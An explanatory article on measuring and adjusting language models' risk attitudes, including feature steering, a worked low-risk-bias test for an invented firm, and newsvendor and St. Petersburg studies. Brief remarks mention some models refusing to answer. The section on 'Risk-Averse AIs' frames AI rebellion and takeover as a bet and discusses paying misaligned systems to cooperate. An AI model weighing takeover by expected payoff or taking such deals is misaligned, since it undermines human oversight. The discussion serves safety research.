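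The training barely changed Llama's choices about gains. Ignoring any distortion of the odds, its certainty equivalent for an even chance of $20 or nothing was $11.33 for these careful personas before training and $11.29 after, so it would still turn down a sure $11 on Emma's behalf. The training material was statements about feelings, with no choices between bets, which may be why it had so little effect on those choices. The labels also came from the same models that had classified 4 per cent of women as risk-loving, so the training probably reinforced the stereotype.

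A newer approach trains a model on a written description of the character it should have, called a constitution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares twelve constitutions that call for risk aversion with three controls. It reports an unwanted side effect, a stronger preference for early rewards. This would be a serious fault in a model that advises a company, because it would underinvest in slow projects even when they carry little risk.

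### Turning up one feature

Chen and colleagues compared giving a model instructions with changing its internal activity directly. At each step, a language model's internal state is a list of a few thousand numbers, each involved in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one, in which most entries are zero at any moment and each entry, called a feature, represents roughly one concept. The autoencoder they used for Gemma has 131,072 features. They matched 7,278 of these to 46 economic topics and chose one feature connected with risk aversion. To steer the model, they added a multiple of that feature's pattern to the internal state and let the model continue.

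Turning the feature up moved Gemma smoothly from the stock fund to the government bonds. Instructing it to be 100 per cent more risk-averse also moved it to the bonds, but this affected other topics too, and the largest side effect was about half as big as the change in risk aversion.

Such side effects can lead to a worse decision. In one test, Gemma chose between Project Alpha, with a net present value of $12 million, and Project Beta, with $7 million. Net present value is what a project adds after all costs, with future money discounted. The prompt stated that both projects carried exactly the same risk, so even an extremely cautious investor should choose Alpha. Gemma always chose Alpha with the feature turned up, but switched to Beta once the instructions to avoid risk became strong enough.

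The name of the losing project may have contributed to this. In finance, "beta" measures how strongly an investment moves with the market, and the instruction increased the model's activity on that topic. Different names would have made a cleaner test. But on a question about bond prices, where there was no such coincidence, instructions also led Gemma to a wrong answer and steering did not.

Steering looks better than instructions for someone who wants advice at a precise level of risk aversion, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that pays to use GPT or Claude doesn't have. The chosen feature's public label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", also covers much more than money. The model was given no odds or returns when choosing between a stock fund and bonds, so a move to bonds could reflect a more pessimistic forecast for stocks as easily as greater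 risk aversion.

It is also uncertain how well a setting chosen for one prompt or game works on others. Chen and colleagues report that a strength calibrated on one prompt has similar effects on related ones. But in Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiment, a pattern from one risk-taking game had little effect in the other.

The same method can change a model's optimism. Chen and colleagues turned down a feature associated with positive sentiment while Gemma classified company news as good or bad. They then simulated trading on its answers. The portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Telling the model to be "less optimistic" made the results much worse. If a model neglects a new technology because it predicts that the technology will fail, the correction should change its optimism rather than lower its risk aversion.

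### Whose attitude a model should have

If developers and users can adjust a model's attitude to risk, they have to decide what it should be. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2024 report series by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, treats that decision as a neglected part of making AI safe and useful. A person can reject a chatbot's advice, but an agent that buys, sells and signs contracts acts on its own attitude to risk.

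The case for matching an agent's risk aversion to the user's is that most people are at least moderately risk-averse, and to very different degrees. Say a client values an even chance of $20 or nothing the same as a sure $7. If a risk-neutral agent turns down a sure $9 for that bet, it raises her average payoff by $1 but gives up $9 for something she values at $7, so she would be right to stop trusting it.

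Matching an agent's risk attitude to its user's can cause problems. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns that an agent matched to a reckless user may endanger other people, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible when it does harm. In a company, it is also unclear who the user is. An agent that learned an executive's attitude could reproduce her excessive caution, so it should base its attitude on the owners' position instead.

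A company can avoid much of the difficulty by having the model estimate the odds and payoffs, then applying its own attitude to risk. For example, a model might estimate that a project has a 40 per cent chance of returning $30 million and otherwise returns nothing. A risk-neutral company values the project at $12 million and should prefer it to a sure $10 million. A family firm with square-root utility and no other wealth values it at $4.8 million and should take the sure sum. Both can use the same estimate without relying on the model's attitude to risk.

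Ouyang and colleagues argue that more ethical models are more cautious, so companies that use them miss profitable investments. The cost could be large, partly because one model may advise thousands of companies and would bias them all in the same direction, whereas human managers vary in how much risk they take. But the evidence that ethics conflicts with risk-taking comes mainly from small models with crude training, and the nearly risk-neutral models of 2026 suggest that a model can be ethical without being too cautious.

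Mikaelson and colleagues worry instead that leading models may be drifting to two extremes, with some refusing to answer and others following expected value whatever the circumstances. Neither kind of model would serve the client who values the bet at $7.

### The case for a cautious AI

Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse as a second line of defence in case the systems turn out to have goals that conflict with people's. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to treat additional resources, such as money and computing power, as less and less valuable. Such a system would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

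*Risk-Averse AIs* compares rebellion to a bet. Suppose a system thinks that rebelling would give it an even chance of controlling everything and otherwise leave it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better choice, and it might not believe so large an offer. A sufficiently risk-averse system would settle for a modest payment that people could credibly promise. The paper suggests paying such systems to reveal that their goals are misaligned, or to do safety research.

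Ordinary risk aversion would not be nearly enough to make a system accept a modest payment in place of an even chance at everything. GPT-4.1, with an r of about 0.29, would take the sure $40, but under the CRRA formula it would still require about 38 per cent of everything to give up that chance. With square-root utility, the required share is 25 per cent. For a modest payment to work, the system's utility has to level off. If it values x dollars at 1 − e^(−x/s), with s equal to $1 million, it will accept about $690,000 in place of an even chance at any fortune, however large.

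A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that risk-seeking systems might be preferable to cautious ones, because they would attempt takeovers that were very likely to fail and so expose themselves. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* is that people could gain much more by making deals with cautious systems than they would learn from a failed takeover, and without the danger that an attempt succeeds. The reply seems right as long as the deals work, but a system that accepts a small offer from its developer might also accept one from a criminal.

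*Risk-Averse AIs* gives two reasons for cautious optimism that the training would work. Many different degrees of risk aversion would be enough, and developers can easily tell which choices to reward. However, they can train only with small stakes, and the risk aversion might not hold when the stakes are enormous. Models' attitudes to risk do change with the size of a bet, but in tests so far the leading models became more cautious as the sums grew, as the proposal requires. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* warns against relying on such training for safety until researchers understand its side effects.

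In principle, this proposal is compatible with good business advice, because it concerns resources that the AI system would control for its own ends. A system could be very cautious about its own computing power and risk-neutral about a client's factory. But in the basic token game, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own, which is the opposite of what a large company would need. Developers who train a model to be cautious for safety should therefore also test what it recommends to clients.

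## A worked test for low-risk bias in a strategic decision

A company that wants to know whether a model would make it too careful can build a test from one of its own decisions. The example below adapts the ladder of sure amounts used in earlier tests. The company, Alder Pumps, and all its results are invented for illustration.

### A supply contract or a new pump

Alder has one free production line next year. It can use the line to supply an existing customer for a sure profit, or to launch a new pump. The launch has a 60 per cent chance of earning $30 million and a 40 per cent chance of earning $5 million, so its expected profit is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = $20 million.

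The prompt removes the usual good reasons for caution. All profits arrive on the same day, are net of all costs and have no effect on later years. Alder has $400 million in reserve and no debt. Its shareholders also own shares in many other companies, and the board has asked for the highest expected profit. Even an owner with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no wealth beyond the $400 million would value the launch at about $19.8 million.

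Alder offers the model ten sure profits, from $12 million to $28 million, and asks each question 50 times in separate conversations. Alder chooses amounts symmetric around $20 million but omits $20 million to avoid ties. The table shows how often two invented models choose the contract.

| Sure profit (illustrative) | $12m | $14m | $16m | $18m | $19m | $21m | $22m | $24m | $26m | $28m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
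| Cautious model | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erratic model | 20% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 80% |

The cautious model switches at about $15 million, so its risk premium is about $5 million, a quarter of the launch's expected profit. Its r under the CRRA formula is about 0.94, within the range of most executives in McKinsey's survey. The erratic model switches at $20 million, so its risk premium is zero.

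The cost of these choices is the expected profit they give up. Taking a sure $16 million gives up $4 million on average, and the cautious model takes it 90 per cent of the time. Over all ten questions, the cautious model gives up an average of $0.72 million per decision. The erratic model gives up $1.15 million, so it is the worse adviser here even though it has no bias towards safety. These averages depend on which sure profits the test includes, so a company should weight each question by how often it expects to face that choice.

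A simple index of low-risk bias is the percentage of safe choices when the launch is worth more, minus the percentage of risky choices when the contract is worth more. The cautious model scores 60 − 0 = 60, and the erratic model scores 33 − 33 = 0. Adding the two percentages instead measures total error, which is 60 for the cautious model and 66 for the erratic one. With 50 repetitions, chance alone could move the erratic model's index by about 8 points in either direction.

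In Marks and Vollberg's bets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B both score about 6 on the index, but Llama 3.1 70B has a total error of 48, compared with 27 for Claude, so its choices were much less reliable. Llama 4 Maverick scores 45, and its total error of 91 is close to the 100 that a model choosing at random would get.

Alder should also check that the model chooses the contract more often as the sure profit rises. Mikaelson and colleagues discarded results that failed this check, including the largest raw shift in their token tests, 4.12 tokens for Qwen3-8B. A large shift can therefore come from answers with no usable switching point.

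### Changing the order, the labels and the status quo

Alder next repeats the test with the order of the options reversed and with their labels swapped. It should average the results across these versions to cancel out any bias towards a position or a letter.

The test also needs versions that vary the status quo. In one, Alder already has the contract and would have to give it up to launch the pump. In another, Alder is already preparing the launch and would have to cancel it to take the contract. People often become more averse to loss when a choice means giving up something certain, and Mikaelson and colleagues expect language models to show similar effects.

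Suppose a model switches at $17 million when the contract is the existing plan and at $23 million when the launch is. The average is $20 million, so the model doesn't prefer safety, but it will give up $3 million to avoid a change. Comparing the two versions separates attachment to existing plans from a preference for safety, which the conditional boldness score in Dai and colleagues' benchmark doesn't do. For a company whose existing business is nearly always the safer option, though, this attachment would cost as much as risk aversion.

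### Removing the story, raising the stakes and hiding the goal

The number-only version has the same odds and amounts but doesn't mention pumps, customers or shareholders. If the cautious model switches at $19.5 million in this version and at $15 million in the full version, the business details account for $4.5 million of its $5 million risk premium. If it switches at $15 million in both, the business details are not the cause of the premium.

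Raising the stakes takes more care. Suppose Alder multiplies every profit by 100 but leaves its reserve at $400 million. The launch is now worth $2 billion on average, but only about $1.6 billion to an owner with logarithmic utility, so greater caution from the model might be a reasonable response to the owner's wealth. If the reserve also grows a hundredfold, the risk premium under logarithmic utility stays below 1 per cent, and a large increase in caution is much harder to justify.

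Alder then removes the sentence about the board's goal and the facts about its shareholders. A model that switches at $15 million without this information and at $20 million with it has a cautious default that a clear instruction can correct. A model that switches at $15 million in both cases is failing to follow the goal, which is much stronger evidence of bias. Alder should also test a case in which the owner prefers a sure $15 million to the launch. A good adviser would then switch at $15 million, while a model that always maximises expected profit would ignore that preference.

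### Giving executives the same questions

Executives can answer the same questions, but not thousands of times. Alder could give each of them the ten sure profits in one randomly chosen version, then compare the group's average switching point with the model's. If the executives' switching points had a standard deviation of $5 million, 100 executives would be enough to estimate the average to within about $1 million. If that average were $13 million, the cautious model would be taking more risk than the executives, but its switching point would still be $5 million below what the board asked for.

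People and models can be asked the same questions in different formats. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, for example, people used a graphical interface and models received text. For a choice as short as Alder's, giving both the same text is easier and avoids any doubt about whether the interface affected the answers.

### Telling bias from prudence

Prudence is hard to recognise from one set of answers. Suppose Alder has no reserve and will close unless it can repay $15 million on the day the profit arrives. It should launch the pump if the contract pays $14 million and take the contract if it pays $16 million. A prudent adviser would switch at about $15 million, just as the cautious model did when Alder was rich. Changing the debt shows which models are responding to it, because their switching point should move with the debt.

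| Model (illustrative) | Switching point with a large reserve and no debt | Switching point with no reserve and a $15m debt | Index with no debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | $15m | $15m | 60 |
| Prudent | $20m | $15m | 0 |
| Ignores the debt | $20m | $20m | 0 |
| Noisy | about $20m, very gradual | about $20m, very gradual | 0 |

The biased model gives the right advice when Alder is in debt, but only by coincidence, so the test has to include the rich company to detect the bias. It also has to include the indebted company to detect the model that ignores the debt, because that model's advice could bankrupt a client.

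### Ordering stock before demand is known

A model can also look cautious because of a habit that has little to do with risk. The newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in inventory management, shows how. A seller must order stock before knowing demand, and unsold units are worthless. Each unit costs c and sells for p. One more unit is worth ordering as long as p times the chance of selling it is greater than c, so the order with the highest expected profit, q*, satisfies

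Pr(demand ≤ q*) = (p − c)/p.

*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) reports experiments in which the price was 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At a cost of 3 francs, the formula gives 9/12, or 75 per cent, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, it gives 25 per cent, so the best order is 75. A risk-averse seller orders less than the best amount in both cases, because every extra unit makes the result worse when demand is low.

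In the first experiment, 33 business students ordered too little when the margin was high and too much when it was low. They lost about 5 per cent of the possible expected profit in the high-margin case and 61 per cent in the low-margin case. The University of Texas at Dallas' page *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* reports a full replication, and according to *Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game*, experienced managers make the same mistake. One explanation is that people start from average demand, 150, and don't adjust far enough.

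Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the problem to three older models, with 15 rounds of orders and feedback.

| Average order | High margin (best order 225) | Low margin (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 |

At the low margin, any order above about 150 loses money on average, and all three models' average orders were above that. Llama 8B even ordered more at the low margin than at the high one. Risk aversion alone cannot explain ordering too much. A researcher who tested only the high margin would have missed this and concluded that all three models were cautious.

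Both studies also raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that no order in that range could lose money. Even a seller who ordered 1,200 units at 9 francs and sold only 901 would make 12 francs. Students who had already studied the problem still ordered too little at the high margin and too much at the low one. GPT-4 made the same errors on a smaller scale, ordering 1,112 units when 1,125 was best and 980 when 975 was best. Llama 8B ordered about 1,000 in both cases, while GPT-4o's orders were within about one unit of the best.

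Liu and colleagues call this version risk-neutral, but profit still depends on demand, so a risk-averse seller would order too little. The version without losses is better evidence against loss aversion. The evidence against risk aversion is that the models ordered too much at the low margin. The models also had the formula in this version, which probably explains much of GPT-4o's accuracy.

The models' explanations could mislead a reader about their attitude to risk. In one low-margin round with the formula supplied, GPT-4 wrongly calculated a best order of 225 and wrote, "I adjust to 210 to mitigate surplus risk." An order of 210 is almost three times the correct best order, even though the explanation sounds careful.

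Alder could add two similar questions about how many pumps to build, one with a high margin and one with a low margin. A risk-averse model would build too few both times. Alder could also vary the wording, as *AIM-Bench* (2025) does when it presents the newsvendor problem either as maximising expected profit or as minimising the shortfall from what perfect information would have earned. The two goals are mathematically the same, so the quantity a model orders shouldn't change.

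### A game with an infinite expected value

Models can look more like people than they are when the gamble is a familiar one. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, a coin game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. The game's expected value is infinite, but 25 or 26 of the models, depending on the randomness setting, gave a finite price for playing it. The median price was $20 or $10, which looks like human caution.

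The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if heads never came. Each of the 20 possible winning tosses adds $1 to the expected value and the no-heads prize adds another $1, for a total of $21. Almost all the models now bid exactly $21.

This makes no sense under any attitude to risk for a model that had bid $10 in the first game. The full game pays at least as much as the shortened one however the coin lands, so nobody should pay more for the shortened one. These models seem to calculate the expected value when it is finite and give a typical human answer when it isn't.

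The models also differed from people when the game was changed in other ways. With $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, 13 to 15 models bid $100 a play, the most they could afford, although 100 plays usually return only about $1,000 in total. When Huang and colleagues asked for the expected value first, 22 models bid $100 a play. Alder should therefore ask for the launch's expected profit only after the model has chosen, because asking earlier could change the choice.

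Huang and colleagues interpret $21 bids as evidence that models don't reason like people, but they took their standard for human behaviour from earlier research and did not give people the same prompts. A bid of $21 would also be fine for a client who wanted to maximise expected value. The evidence against a stable attitude to risk is a lower bid for the better game than for the worse one.

Alder can make similar changes to its own case. If the launch's best outcome falls from $30 million to $25 million, its expected profit falls to $17 million, and the model's switching point should fall too. If the worst outcome rises from $5 million to $10 million, the switching point should rise. If the switching point moves the wrong way, the model has no stable preference for the test to measure.

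### Many periods, unknown odds and real money

A model that passes every version of Alder's test could still invest too little when it runs a business for months. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. The nine models examined in detail, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, all bought less than the rule, by 5 to 42 per cent. Runs with smaller purchases tended to earn less.

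Pessimism about demand doesn't fully explain this. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 per cent of that amount. After seven days without enough broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage, kept its orders low and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

Risk aversion is one possible cause of the low purchases, but so is a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. Buying less wasn't reliably safe, because customers who received short deliveries later ordered less and emergency supplies cost about two and a half times the normal price. GPT-6 Astra also earned more than the fixed rule despite buying less, so low purchases alone don't prove a costly bias. Sales records don't include customers who found empty shelves, which makes buying too little hard to notice. Alder's one-year choice has none of this feedback.

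The test also tells the model that the launch has a 60 per cent chance of success, but real product launches don't come with known odds. Alder could replace the figure with a range of 40 to 80 per cent and ask the model for its own estimate. If that estimate was still 60 per cent but the model switched at $17 million instead of $20 million, the difference would suggest an aversion to vague odds. This would not show how the model estimates odds from a messy file of sales reports.

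A hypothetical recommendation also does not show what a model would do with access to Alder's bank account. Mikaelson and colleagues say that choices between lotteries are not guaranteed to predict how models behave when they act on their own. Alder could have the model make recommendations alongside its managers for a year, recording each one before the result is known, but it would still not find out what most of the rejected projects would have earned.
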